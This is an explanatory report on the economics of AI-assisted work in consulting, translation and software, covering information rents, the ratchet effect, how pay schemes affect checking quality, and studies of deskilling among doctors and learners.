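A seller who privately knows its own costs can earn an extra profit, which economists call an information rent. A simpler case than the paper's shows why. A project is worth €8,000 to a client. An ordinary firm needs at least €6,000 to do it and a firm with better AI needs only €3,000, but the client can't tell which firm it is dealing with. If the client offers €6,000, either firm accepts, and the firm with better AI makes €3,000 more than it needed. If the client offers €3,000, an ordinary firm refuses, and the client loses the €2,000 it would have gained from the project. The lower offer gains the client more on average only if the chance that the firm has better AI is above 40%.

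In the model, the client can instead offer a choice of contracts and make the one meant for ordinary firms less attractive. Efficient firms then gain less by posing as ordinary, but ordinary firms also do less work. The formula in the paper's appendix implies that each efficient firm's extra profit shrinks as such firms become more common, although the accompanying text states the opposite. The formula makes more sense, because a client who expects most firms to be efficient will bargain harder. Hidden savings should therefore be most profitable for the first firms to adopt AI.

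The consultant and the client bargain over the surplus, which is the value of the work minus the cost of effort and risk. In Proposition 4 of the appendix, the consultant receives a share λ of the surplus and the client receives 1 − λ. With a surplus of €10,000 and a λ of 30%, the consultant gets €3,000 and the client €7,000. If a better contract raises the surplus to €12,000, they get €3,600 and €8,400.

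The two sides divide the gains by adjusting the fixed fee, without changing the weights on results and hours. A client who replaces hourly billing with payment for results may therefore increase the total gains without getting a larger share of them. The efficient firm earns its extra profit on top of the share set by λ, so it earns something even if the client has all the bargaining power.

The model does not include competition between consulting firms, which Brynjolfsson and Petropoulos leave to later research. In the €100 example, the client gained €28 with competition and nothing without it.

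Brynjolfsson and Petropoulos compare the model's predictions with the public pricing practices of a few selected companies. They present the fit as a sign that the theory is plausible, but the model has not been tested empirically. For example, McKinsey gets about a quarter of its global fees from outcome-based pricing, which is consistent with the model but does not show that AI caused the shift to that pricing.

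They disclose several links with Accenture, one of the companies they discuss. Three of its senior executives spoke with them informally, and the company gave money to the Stanford Digital Economy Lab, where Brynjolfsson works. According to the disclosure, Accenture did not commission the paper and had no right to review it. Still, the paper is written for consulting executives, and a guide for their clients might have said more about how to reduce the extra profit.

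### When the buyer knows more

In translation, the buyer often has the advantage. An agency that supplies the machine's draft can compare thousands of jobs, while a freelancer sees only a few. Suppose the agency knows that its drafts save 20% of the time on average, but asks for a 30% discount. A freelancer who used to earn €50 an hour would then earn €43.75, or 12.5% less. After two or three slow jobs, the freelancer can't easily tell whether the discount is too high or the texts were unusually hard.

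Freelancers gain the advantage when they run the machine themselves. The Belgian freelancers who charged the full rate and used machine translation without telling the client were in the same position as a consulting firm that hides its use of AI.

### The ratchet effect

A buyer may cut a worker's rate after seeing higher output. Workers who expect this hold back effort or hide faster methods, a response economists call the ratchet effect.

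Suppose a freelancer corrects 800 words an hour at €0.06 a word and earns €48 an hour. A better method raises output to 1,000 words an hour and earnings to €60. If the agency notices and cuts the rate to €0.048, the freelancer is back at €48 an hour but has to correct 200 more words to earn it. A freelancer who expects this has good reason to keep the method secret.

A freelancer whose work isn't timed can correct 1,000 words an hour, finish early and keep the time saved. But if the agency's software times the work, the freelancer can hide the new speed only by working more slowly, and then neither side benefits. Monitoring can therefore destroy some of the gains that the buyer hoped to share. This risk is greatest when pay depends on each person's own speed, as it does at Unbabel. It is smaller at Translated, which uses an average across translators, because one person's speed hardly changes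 the rate.

Taylor observed in *Shop Management* that after two or three cuts in their piece rate, workmen became determined to prevent another by working slowly. The same reasoning applies to firms. A software supplier that tells its client exactly how much time AI saved also reveals how large a price cut the client can demand at renewal.

### The cotton price lists

Buyers can avoid the ratchet effect by committing in advance to a rule for sharing the gains. The price lists of the Lancashire cotton industry set such rules. Later versions of the Oldham list shared the gains from running machines faster. The Bolton list adjusted the rate for the number of spindles on a machine but not for its speed, so spinners kept more of the gain when a machine ran faster.

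Take an invented machine that normally spins 600 pounds of yarn a week, for a wage of 30 shillings, or 360 pence. The rate is 0.6 pence a pound. If the machine then runs faster and spins 720 pounds, the possible rules give these results:

| Rule | Rate per pound | Weekly wage |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral discount | 0.50d. | 30s. |
| Gain shared equally | 0.55d. | 33s. |
| Rate unchanged | 0.60d. | 36s. |

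Oldham's later rule corresponds to the middle row if the two sides shared the gains equally, and Bolton's rule corresponds to the last row. Under either rule, a spinner could work faster without losing the whole benefit at the next negotiation. The commitment was credible because employers' associations and unions negotiated the lists for a whole district, which made it hard for one mill to cut its rates alone.

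Freelance translators have no such list. Girletti and Lefer note that the law sometimes discourages translators' associations even from providing data on prices. Translated's promise to split its gains equally resembles the Oldham clause, but the company made the promise alone and measures the gains itself.

### Page prices in an EU contract

The European Commission buys translation from companies, which often pass the work on to freelancers. Slator's *Trad 23 Translation Contract* reports that 30 English–German translators wrote to the Commission's president about falling prices and about being expected to translate more each day because of machine translation. They asked the Commission to make its contractors pay freelancers a fixed percentage of the page price, and to set a minimum price per page.

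The contract, TRAD23, runs through 2026 and can be renewed twice for a year. Its page prices differ greatly by language. The table converts them at 250 words a page:

| From English into | Price per page | Price per word |
|---|---|---|
| Romanian | €12.00–19.75 | €0.05–0.08 |
| Greek | €12.50–13.50 | €0.05 |
| Irish | €60.00–65.19 | €0.24–0.26 |

These are the prices the Commission pays the contractor. If a contractor kept 38% and passed on the rest, a freelancer translating into Greek would earn a little over 3 cents a word, or about €16 an hour at 500 words an hour. A freelancer translating into Irish would earn about 15 or 16 cents a word. Living costs explain part of the difference, but EU institutions have also long had trouble finding Irish translators. That scarcity seems to keep their prices up, much as weak competition among freelancers does in the €100 example.

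The Commission weighted quality at 70% and price at 30% when it compared bids. A spokesperson said this was the highest weight for quality that the rules allow, and that bidders still had to compete on price. If most bidders score about the same on quality, price can decide the contract despite its lower weight.

The translators who signed the letter wanted higher pay, and the new prices alone do not show how much rates had fallen. The proposed minimum would protect freelancers better than the proposed fixed percentage, under which their pay would fall with the page price. If freelancers received 60% of the price, a cut from €20 to €15 a page would lower their pay from €12 to €9.

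### Agency margins

The 179 language companies in ELIS Research's *European Language Industry Survey 2025* (2025) reported a stable average gross margin of 38% on translation. Gross margin is what remains of the client's payment after the direct costs of the job, mostly payments to translators. If agencies were keeping the savings from machine translation, this margin should be rising.

When prices fall, a stable percentage margin still leaves less money for both the agency and its translators. If the client's price drops from €100 to €90 and the margin stays at 38%, the agency's share falls from €38 to €34.20 and the translators' share from €62 to €55.80. Rent, software and office staff cost the same as before, so the agency's profit falls by more than 10%. This may explain why the companies also reported lower profitability.

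The survey mainly covers small companies, with 88% earning less than €5 million a year. Freelancers said the strongest pressure on prices came from large companies. Slator's *TransPerfect Posts 7% Growth in 2025* reports that TransPerfect, one of the largest language companies, increased its revenue to $1.32 billion. But traditional language services now bring in less than half of that, and revenue doesn't show whether the company kept more of each translation fee.

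The client and the freelancer could both benefit from cutting out the agency. An agency with a 38% margin that pays a freelancer €0.10 a word charges the client about €0.16. Belgian freelancers charge direct clients €0.12 on average, so at these prices the client would save about 4 cents a word and the freelancer would gain 2. But the freelancer would have to find the client and do the agency's administrative work. Many freelancers want more direct clients, but few have managed to get them, according to Girletti and Lefer's summary of the ELIS data.

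### Lower rates or less work

A translator's income can fall because the rate per word drops or because there are fewer words to translate. If the rate falls by 10% and the volume by 20%, income falls by 28%. Income can also fall when work shifts from translation to post-editing, even if the rate for each stays the same. A freelancer who charges €0.10 a word for translation and €0.06 for post-editing earns 13% less per word when post-editing rises from 20% to 50% of all words. In a survey, this freelancer could truthfully report stable rates and a falling income.

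The 2024 ELIS survey was the first in which freelancers reported an overall decline in both prices and activity. The 2025 edition, with 654 freelancers, found a further fall in prices. Among the language companies, 50% reported that revenue fell in 2024, by an average of 19%, and 18% reported that it rose, by an average of 16%. If revenue was unchanged at the rest, the average company's revenue fell by about 7%.

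Results from individual countries help to separate prices from volume. ELIS Research scores each answer from −2 for a strong decrease to +2 for a strong increase. The scores show how many companies reported a change and whether they considered it strong, but not its percentage. The table shows average scores for 2024 in five countries with enough answers to meet the survey's own standard:

| Country (companies) | Revenue | Prices charged to clients | Prices paid to suppliers |
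|---|---|---|---|
| Belgium (10) | −0.80 | 0.00 | −0.20 |
| France (24) | −0.65 | −0.35 | −0.09 |
| Italy (23) | −0.39 | −0.43 | +0.26 |
| Spain (16) | −0.06 | −0.25 | −0.19 |
| United Kingdom (13) | −0.38 | +0.50 | +0.42 |

British companies reported higher prices but lower revenue, which suggests that they had less work. Belgian companies also seem to have lost volume, since their prices to clients did not change on balance. Italian companies charged clients less while paying suppliers more, so their own margins probably shrank. These are small groups reporting their own impressions, and ELIS Research warns that the answers partly reflect market sentiment.

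Fewer than half of freelancers considered freelancing a viable long-term career, and 23% were thinking of giving it up. According to Girletti and Lefer, confidence among those with less than two years' experience fell from 69% in 2024 to 41% in 2025. *Quebec Translators in the Age of AI* (Bowker and Rodrigues, 2026) notes that the 2026 edition again reported a lower volume of work.

Other surveys had less negative results. In a 2024 European Language Council survey of 600 people, most of them freelancers, about 70% said their rates had risen or stayed the same, and only 35.5% reported less work, according to Girletti and Lefer. CBTI, the Belgian translators' association, surveyed 114 people, and roughly equal numbers reported that their revenue had risen, fallen or stayed the same in 2024.

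The difference may lie in who answered. France, Italy and Hungary supplied 40% of the freelancers in the 2025 ELIS survey. The European Language Council's figure also combines higher rates with unchanged ones, and if prices rise by 5%, an unchanged rate is a real pay cut of nearly 5%. Questions about rates also wouldn't reveal a shift towards post-editing.

Market-wide data suggest that prices fell. Barbier and Munch (2026), in a presentation for the French association of translation agencies, cite an estimate by CSA Research that the market shrank by 4.5% in 2023 while volumes were broadly stable. If both claims are right, the average price fell by about 4 or 5%, either because rates fell, because clients chose cheaper services, or both.

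### Whether AI caused the decline

In the 2025 ELIS survey, 77% of language companies blamed their falling activity on structural changes in the industry, mainly the rapid adoption of language technology. Only 9% blamed outside factors such as the economy. The companies know their clients, but they can't observe how much work those clients would have ordered without AI.

Bowker and Rodrigues surveyed translators in Quebec's professional association about AI in late 2025. Respondents commonly reported losing work to AI tools, although many were unsure whether they had. Of the 197 who answered a question about leaving the profession because of AI, 29% were considering it and 18% were undecided. Most respondents had more than ten years' experience, so the survey provides little evidence about beginners. People who had already left the profession would probably not have responded, while those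 most worried about AI may have been more likely to respond.

Comparing places with different exposure to machine translation gives better evidence of cause. Frey and Llanos-Paredes (2025), in *Lost in Translation*, compared local US labour markets between 2010 and 2023. Where Google Translate use rose by one percentage point more, translator employment grew by about 0.7 percentage points less. They estimated that there would have been about 28,000 more translator jobs without machine translation.

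The estimate is of slower growth, so the number of translators may still have risen. The areas may also have differed in other ways, such as migration or the local mix of industries, that affected both the use of Google Translate and the demand for translators. Nearly all of the period studied came before today's language models, so the effect may now be larger.

### How much reaches wages

Economists use the term "pass-through" for the share of employees' time savings that turns into higher pay. *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2025) studied pass-through in Denmark by linking a survey of 25,000 workers in 11 occupations, including software developers and legal professionals, to official records of their earnings and working hours.

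Users of AI chatbots reported saving about 3% of their working time on average. Humlum and Vestergaard found almost no effect on earnings or recorded hours, and estimated that only 3 to 7% of the productivity gain reached workers' pay. For an employee who earns €50,000 a year, a 3% time saving is worth €1,500, of which €45 to €105 would reach the employee as higher pay.

The figures cover the first two years of chatbots, when savings were small and few employers had reorganised work around chatbots. Salaries also usually change only once a year, while an agency can change a freelancer's rate with the next job. Employers may not have kept all of the 93 to 97% that didn't reach wages. They may have passed some of it on to clients through lower prices. Employees may also have kept some as an easier working day, which is more likely if their employer doesn't know how much time they save.

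## What the pay schemes do to quality

A low rate can be expensive for the buyer if the worker responds by checking less carefully. The buyer may not notice, because a machine translation that leaves out "not" still reads well. Nor can the buyer tell from the finished text whether the translator compared it with the original or only glanced at it.

*Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) models how pay affects a worker who divides attention among several tasks and finds effort equally hard on each. If only one task pays, the worker shifts attention to it. A teacher paid by test scores may neglect students' curiosity and writing, and a factory worker paid by the piece may produce more pieces of worse quality.

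In the theory, most people do some good work without an extra reward, but rewarding quantity becomes riskier the harder quality is to measure. Sometimes a fixed wage is best, even if the employer can count output perfectly. By this reasoning, post-editors are in a difficult position, because a buyer can easily count their words, edits and hours but can't easily measure the attention they give to a sentence that looks right.

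### What each scheme rewards

Suppose a translator receives a 1,000-word machine translation. Comparing every sentence with the original takes an hour. Reading only the translation takes half an hour, and the translator can fix awkward phrases that way but will miss most errors of meaning.

At €0.06 a word, both methods pay €60 for 1,000 words, so the careful translator earns €60 an hour and the quick one €120. Corrections take unpaid time, so translators have a reason to accept the machine's text, and a lower rate adds to the pressure. At €0.04 a word, a translator who needs €50 an hour has to finish in 48 minutes, less than the hour that the full comparison takes.

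Payment by edit distance has nearly the opposite effect. Translators earn the least when they read carefully and find nothing wrong, and they can earn a lot by making needless changes. Under the bands in Girletti and Lefer's class, a translator who had changed 250 of the 1,000 words would earn €40, and replacing ten more words with synonyms would raise the pay to €80.

Some buyers discourage needless changes through their instructions. The linguists who worked on *LangMark* (2025), a collection of post-edited translations, had to use "as much of the MT output as possible." This instruction is sensible when pay depends on edit distance, because translators then earn more by changing more. A low word rate already encourages them to change little, and the instruction adds to that pressure.

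Hourly pay covers the full hour even if the translator finds no errors. But it rewards slowness, because at €50 an hour, stretching a one-hour job to 90 minutes earns another €25. Unbabel's daily adjustment of hourly rates discourages this, but a careful editor benefits only if the company's quality measure detects the errors that a hasty editor misses.

A fixed fee rewards speed over quality unless the supplier is responsible for fixing defects. The 100-hour software project took 85 hours with AI, including 30 hours of review and testing. A supplier that skips half of the review and testing raises its revenue from $118 to $143 an hour. If the supplier must repair faulty code for free, and a repair takes 40 hours, skipping those 15 hours saves time on average only if it raises the chance of a repair by less than 37.5 percentage points.

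### When skipping a check pays

The same reasoning applies to any check. Skipping it pays if:

**value of the time saved > added chance of a penalty × size of the penalty**

Holstein, Hemmer and colleagues (2025), in *When Thinking Pays Off*, derive a similar rule for someone who can either accept a machine's answer or work out their own. Accepting pays if:

**machine's chance of being right ≥ person's chance of being right − cost of effort / (reward + penalty)**

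Suppose a right answer earns 6 cents, a wrong one earns nothing, and working out an answer takes effort worth 1 cent. The last term is then 1/6, or about 17 percentage points. A person who would be right 90% of the time does better financially by accepting the machine's answer whenever it has at least about a 73% chance of being right. This holds even if the person knows the machine is less accurate, because the extra accuracy would earn less than the effort is worth.

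A bonus for each right answer that people work out themselves can remove the distortion. The bonus must equal the cost of effort divided by the person's chance of being right, which is about 1.1 cents here. The model also assumes that somebody marks every answer. In translation, many errors go unnoticed, so checking is even less profitable.

### Low pay and full liability

Under the European Parliament's instructions of April 2026, contractors are responsible for the whole text, including exact matches unless the Parliament tells them not to change those. The Parliament marks a random sample of each translation out of 100. A mark from 30 to 59 costs the contractor half the fee, and a mark below 30 costs the whole fee.

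Under the Parliament's usual weights, the 10,000-word job from the section on discount grids pays €660 at €0.10 a word. Only €20 of that is for the 2,000 words of exact matches. Checking them at the speed of the Spanish translators in the 2015 experiment would take 49 minutes, worth €41 at €50 an hour. The contractor is therefore paid €20 for €41 of work, but risks losing €330 or €660 by skipping it.

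Skipping the check can still be profitable despite these penalties. With €330 at stake, it is profitable if it raises the risk of the deduction by less than about 12 percentage points. If the matches contain one error and the sample covers a tenth of the text, the sample will miss the error nine times out of ten. Even if the sample includes the error, that may not bring the mark below 60. With five errors in different places, the sample has about a 41% chance of including at least one.

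The Parliament may also ask the contractor to correct a poor translation without extra pay, and it makes no deduction if the new version is acceptable. This is fair to someone who made an honest mistake, but it weakens the deterrent. If the corrections take two hours, being caught costs €100 instead of €330, and the contractor gains financially by skipping the check as long as this raises the risk of being caught by less than 41 percentage points. The first mark still counts in the Parliament's quality monitoring, so a contractor who wants to keep the contract has another reason to be careful.

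Unjustified late delivery also costs half the fee, and the Parliament can always see when a translation is late. A contractor who is 49 minutes behind can check the matches and lose €330 for certain, or skip the checking and probably lose nothing. This is the problem Holmstrom and Milgrom describe, because lateness is easier to measure than checking.

### Experiments that vary the pay

Holstein and colleagues tested their model on 180 online workers, who had five minutes to identify up to 30 distorted images. For each image, workers saw a machine's answer and its confidence level, and could accept that answer or choose one themselves. One group received 6 pence per correct answer. A second received 3 pence per correct answer, plus 3 pence if they had chosen it themselves. A third received 3 pence per correct answer, plus 6 pence if they had chosen it themselves on an image where the machine's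 confidence was low.

| Result | No bonus | Bonus on every image | Bonus where the machine was unsure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted the machine's answer directly | 51% | 13% | 20% |
| Correct, all images | 64.3% | 63.2% | 65.3% |
| Correct, images where people usually beat the machine | 49.9% | 48.2% | 57.3% |
| Chose to answer but gave the machine's answer | 17% | 45% | 32% |

Pay clearly changed how often people accepted the machine's answer, but its effect on accuracy is much less certain. The paper reports the differences in accuracy as statistically significant, although with 60 people in each group, a one-point difference could easily be chance. The 7-point gain on images where people usually beat the machine is more interesting, though it is also small compared with the differences between participants.

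The bonus on every image also encouraged people to cheat by choosing to answer and then copying the machine. Some of the matching answers were probably honest agreement, but several participants said they copied for the money. Payment by edit distance has a similar weakness, since it rewards people for making edits even if they haven't checked anything.

In a larger experiment, a bonus had no meaningful effect. Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, had 2,784 people check emissions figures that an AI had supposedly taken from company reports. The task paid £1.95, and half the participants could win another 75p if they were among the most accurate 10%. That chance was worth only about 7.5p to an average participant, so we can't infer much from the result about larger or more certain rewards.

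The experiment also varied the work needed to report an error. Some participants only had to mark a figure as wrong, while others also had to enter the right one. Those with the extra step accepted more wrong figures but rejected fewer correct ones, so their overall accuracy was no lower. A post-editor paid by the word faces the same extra step with every correction.

Other experiments suggest that bonuses work only under certain conditions. In *Incentivizing High Quality Crowdwork* (2015), Ho, Slivkins and colleagues tested bonuses on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small online tasks. According to Holstein and colleagues, the bonuses improved quality only where more effort led to better work. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022) compared a high and a low bonus for people working with an AI. According to *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025),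 the higher bonus reduced overreliance. That paper also tested an accuracy bonus and found no overall improvement. The bonus seemed to help on items the AI had got wrong, but that result was barely significant.

Piece rates don't always harm quality. Al-Ubaydli, Andersen and colleagues (2012), in *Carrots that Look Like Sticks*, hired temporary workers for two days to prepare letters for a charity. One group earned $9 an hour, and the other $8 an hour plus $0.20 per envelope. The second group produced about as much, with better quality. The explanation is that the workers didn't know how closely anyone would inspect the envelopes, and an employer who counted them seemed likely to check them too. No machine did any of the work, but the same explanation could apply to post-editing. It may apply less to freelancers who have worked for an agency for years, because they probably know whether anyone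 reads the translations.

None of these experiments compares a word rate, hourly pay and payment by edit distance for professional post-editors. The closest evidence on translators' pay is *The Effect of Translators' Payment on the Quality of Translations* (Jalali and Imani, 2024), which compared well-paid and badly paid jobs by ten Iranian translators. Most did good work even for low fees, although some had left their jobs out of frustration. But the translators chose which translations to submit, and 39 of the 49 invited declined to take part. The paper also cites interviews with eight Finnish translators, some of whom saw no need for high quality at low pay. One said, "they don't pay me by the hour; why should I worry about it".

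### Errors that checkers miss

Other studies leave pay unchanged and show only how often people miss errors. In Beck and colleagues' experiment, participants caught 82% of the figures with a wrong digit, but only 31% of those that broke the rules on which emissions to count. They took about as long over wrong figures as over correct ones. Participants sceptical of AI were more accurate, mainly because they accepted fewer wrong figures.

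*QE4PE* (2025) had 24 professional translators correct machine translations containing 13 planted critical errors, such as reversed statements or changed numbers. Those who saw suspicious words highlighted corrected 16 to 20% more of the planted errors than those who didn't. So translators working without highlights missed some serious errors that they could have found. Most translators nevertheless said the highlights had not helped them find errors, and some found them distracting.

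The study found no clear link between a translator's speed and how much the text improved. Hurrying could still harm quality, because faster translators may be more skilled, and the study did not test what happens when a low rate makes the same person work faster.

The revision stage of the Czech experiment shows how hard it is to judge a checker's work from the number of changes. Zouhar and colleagues scored the similarity between each text before and after revision, with 1 meaning no change. The revisers changed little in one system's unedited output, which scored 0.92. The post-editors in the first stage had changed the same system's output much more, for a score of 0.80.

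One explanation is that many of the post-editors' changes were matters of taste, since the revisers had instructions to correct only real errors. Another is that the revisers missed errors because the text read so well. They even changed a finished human translation, which scored 0.87, more than the unedited machine output. The similarity scores alone are not enough to tell which explanation is right, and a buyer who counts edits has the same problem.

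The evidence from law is more limited. In the 2025 experiment with law students, some who used o1-preview handed in invented material, but the experiment did not vary their pay. Holstein and colleagues expect overreliance to be a particular problem in legal review because lawyers have large caseloads and little time. It may also be a particular problem in code review, because a security flaw, unlike a crash, can go unnoticed for as long as a wrong clause in a contract.

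### The quality of the finished work

Post-editing does not necessarily produce worse translations. *Post-editese* (Toral, 2019) reviews several studies in which post-edited texts had about as many errors as human translations, or fewer. In one study of Wikipedia articles translated into Arabic, French and German, readers judged the post-edited sentences better in all three languages. In another study, of a software manual, readers rated the post-edited version more accurate, but 63% preferred the human translation overall, and it scored higher for style.

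Toral's own analysis found differences that an error count would miss. Post-edited texts used a 1 to 5% smaller range of words than human translations in all six comparisons. They also tended to stay closer to the original's sentence lengths and grammar. Some comparisons are imperfect, because volunteers may have produced the human translations in one set of texts, and the human translations in another set were made from a different original language.

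This flatter style hardly matters in a manual, but it could in an advertisement or a novel. A word rate pays the same for a dull sentence as for a lively one, so the translator has little financial reason to rewrite the dull one. But Toral did not vary pay, and seeing the machine's wording first may be enough to flatten the style.

Some evidence suggests that fixed prices improve the quality of software. Brynjolfsson and Petropoulos cite a 2010 study by Gopal and Koka, who argue that suppliers with fixed-price contracts put in more effort and deliver better work than those paid for time and materials. A supplier that pays for its own mistakes has a good reason to do the job properly the first time, as long as the mistakes are found while it still has to fix them. The study predates AI coding tools, which can produce code that looks finished long before anyone has checked it.

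### Remedies

The simplest remedy is to pay for the time that checking takes. In the Parliament example, paying €41 instead of €20 for the exact matches would add about 3% to the price of the job. The contractor would no longer lose money by checking carefully, but could still take the €41 without checking.

A buyer can check whether a translator read a draft carefully by planting errors in it. Suppose the translator finds eight of ten planted errors and corrects 40 real ones. If the planted errors are as hard to find as the real ones, the translator catches 80% of errors, so the draft probably contained 50 real errors, of which ten remain. A bonus for each planted error found would also reward careful reading of a draft with few real errors.

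The method fails if the planted errors are easier to catch than the real ones. If the planted errors are wrong digits but the real ones are like the rule-based errors in Beck and colleagues' experiment, the translator may have caught only 31% of the real errors. The 40 corrections would then mean the draft had about 129 errors, with 89 remaining. The buyer also has to remove any planted errors the translator misses before publishing the text.

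Sampling finished work is cheaper, but it requires a large penalty. In the 1,000-word example, a translator who reads only the translation saves half an hour, worth €25. If the buyer thoroughly checks one job in ten, the penalty has to be at least €250, although the job pays €60. If the buyer can withhold no more than the fee, it has to check at least 42% of jobs. Sampling works better in long relationships than for single jobs, because a translator who could lose a regular client has much more than €60 at stake.

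The mark should also reflect how much harm an error could do. *Machine Translation and Post-Editing* gives 1 point for a minor error, 5 for a major one and 25 for a critical one. On that scale, a text with one critical error scores worse than a text with 20 minor ones. A simple count would rank them the other way round and reward translators for fixing trivial errors.

Holmstrom and Milgrom suggest changing the job as well as the pay. In their model, an employer should give easily measured tasks to one worker, with strong incentives, and hard-to-measure tasks to another. An agency could pay one person by the word to correct obvious mistakes and another by the hour to compare the result with the original. But two people would have to read the text, which could use up much of the time the machine saved.

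A warranty makes the seller repair defects that appear after delivery. It works best when defects appear soon and the buyer can trace them to the seller. A software fault may show up within weeks, while a badly worded contract clause may cause no trouble for years. Forrester advises software suppliers to sell "assurance as a service" and clients to demand evidence that a supplier can make their software more reliable. This analyst's recommendation is untested, but a supplier that offers free repairs at least has its own money at stake.

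Automated tests can check code after every change at little cost, which makes many defects hard to hide. But if the client pays for each feature that passes its tests, the supplier has little reason to work on qualities the tests don't cover, such as security and readability, much as a teacher paid by test scores has little reason to teach untested material. The client can keep some tests secret until delivery and pay a separate reviewer by the hour to look for problems the tests miss.

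## Evidence on deskilling

A careful check is worth paying for only if the person doing it can recognise an error. People may lose that ability, or never acquire it, if a machine does most of the work.

"Deskilling" can mean that experienced workers lose skills they no longer practise, that beginners never acquire those skills, or that employers redesign jobs to need less skill, whether or not workers have lost any. Harry Braverman made the best-known case for the third claim in *Labor and Monopoly Capital* (1974). He argued that managers split skilled work into planning, which they keep for themselves, and simple tasks, which they can give to lower-paid workers.

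Each claim needs its own evidence. To show that experienced workers have lost skill, a researcher has to test them without the machine before and after a period of use, ideally alongside people who never used it. To show that beginners learn less, a researcher can teach one group with the machine and a similar group without it, then test both without it. To show that a job has been redesigned, a researcher can look for changes in its tasks, its training requirements and the people employers hire. Autor and Thompson, for example, compared old and new task descriptions and found that some jobs came to need more expertise and others less.

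People's performance while using AI shows little about their own skill. *Generative AI in Action* (2026) describes a large randomised experiment in customer service at the online retailer Alibaba. An AI assistant raised customer ratings most for the weakest agents and lowered them for the best. The best agents may not have lost any skill, because the tool may simply have suited them poorly. Most companies only have data on how people perform with AI. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) points out that records of AI use are much better evidence of how people apply the skills they have than of whether they are forming new ones.

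### Experienced doctors without their AI

The strongest evidence that professionals lose skill comes from medicine. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied 19 endoscopists at four Polish centres, each of whom had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. In late 2021 the centres introduced software that highlights suspicious growths on screen, but the doctors still did some examinations without it. The study compared 795 unaided examinations from the three months before the change with 648 from the three months after.

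The share of examinations in which the doctor found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. Zhou (2025), who reviews the study in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, considers the finding important but cautions that the study did not report how long doctors spent looking, which strongly affects how much they find. Zhou also notes that the fall in the average number of adenomas per examination, from 0.54 to 0.43, could be due to chance, and that the number of advanced adenomas did not change.

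The patients also differed. The share of women fell from 62% to 55%, but men in the study were more likely to have adenomas, so this change should have raised the detection rate. Other differences could still explain why the rate fell, especially as it is unclear whether chance alone decided who had an examination without AI. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) calls the field evidence for deskilling "one contested observational study". A review from October 2026, *Augmentation or erosion?*, found no other direct evidence that clinicians had lost skill.

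A Norwegian trial published in June 2026 found no such loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI. The table shows how often they found a polyp of at least 5 mm:

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
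| Experienced (6) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Inexperienced (7) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The experienced doctors did about as well afterwards as before, with three improving and three getting worse. But the results are statistically compatible with anything between a fall to about 23% and a rise to about 31%, so they don't rule out a loss nearly as large as the Polish one. The experienced doctors also found no more polyps with AI than without it, so perhaps they never relied on it enough to lose much skill.

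Pedersen and colleagues suggest another explanation for the difference. The Polish doctors were still using AI during the period when they did their unaided examinations, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. The loss in Poland may therefore be real but temporary. A similar loss could still affect a translator who post-edits four days a week and translates from scratch on the fifth, because this translator, like the Polish doctors, does some work unaided while still using AI for the rest.

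If translators do lose speed this way, the loss would also distort their discounts. Suppose a translator produces 500 words an hour from scratch and 800 when correcting machine drafts. The neutral discount, which leaves hourly earnings unchanged, is 37.5%. After a few years of post-editing, the translator manages only 400 words an hour from scratch but still corrects 800. A new timed test would put the neutral discount at 50%, although the translator corrects drafts no faster than before. At a full rate of €0.10 a word, hourly earnings from post-editing would fall from €50 to €40.

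### Beginners who learn with AI

The evidence on beginners is better, because researchers can assign them to groups at random. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) gave 52 programmers two short tasks using Trio, a code library none of them had used before. Half had an AI assistant that could write the whole solution, and the others had only the instructions and web search. Everyone then took a quiz without AI.

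The AI group scored 50% on average and the other group 67%, according to Anthropic, the AI company where Shen and Tamkin did the research. The paper also reports the gap as 4.15 points out of 27, which is about 15 percentage points, not 17. The AI group finished about two minutes sooner, but that difference could easily be due to chance.

The gap was widest on questions about finding errors in code, the skill a person needs to review a machine's work. Shen and Tamkin think the group without AI learned this skill by making mistakes. The typical programmer in that group ran into three errors and had to resolve them alone, while the typical programmer in the AI group ran into one.

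How people used the assistant seemed to matter a great deal:

| Use of the AI assistant | People | Average time | Quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 min | 39% |
| Asked questions at first, then had it write the code | 4 | 22 min | 35% |
| Had it find and fix errors repeatedly | 4 | 31 min | 24% |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 22 min | 65% |
| Asked for code with explanations | 3 | 24 min | 68% |
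| Had it write the code, then asked questions about it | 2 | 24 min | 86% |

These groups are tiny, and the participants chose their own approach, so those who asked good questions may have been better learners anyway. Still, the table suggests a conflict between pay and learning. At a fixed price per task, a programmer who let the machine write everything would have earned about 13% more an hour than one who asked only about concepts, and would have learned much less.

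The session took about an hour and the quiz came straight afterwards, so the quiz doesn't measure what participants remembered a month later. Although the participants were new to Trio, more than half had at least seven years of programming experience. The assistant used GPT-4o, an old model that answered questions in a chat window. Today's coding agents require less input from the user, and Shen and Tamkin expect that to reduce learning further.

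Schoolchildren show a similar pattern over a longer period. PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning* describes a trial by Bastani and colleagues (2025) with nearly 1,000 students at a Turkish high school. Over four 90-minute sessions, some students practised mathematics with their books and notes, some with an ordinary chatbot, and some with a version that had safeguards to protect learning. When the students later worked without AI, those who had used the ordinary chatbot got grades 17% lower than those who had practised without one. The safeguards removed most of this harm.

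In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026), 354 people solved fraction problems, some with an AI that would give them the answers. The researchers then removed the AI without warning. People who had used it solved fewer of the next three problems and gave up more readily. The test followed immediately, so annoyance at losing the tool may explain some of the difference. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) used logic puzzles and let participants decide whether to ask an AI for help. They improved less in the short term where the AI's help replaced their own reasoning. However, people who found the puzzles hard were probably more likely to ask, which could explain part of this result.

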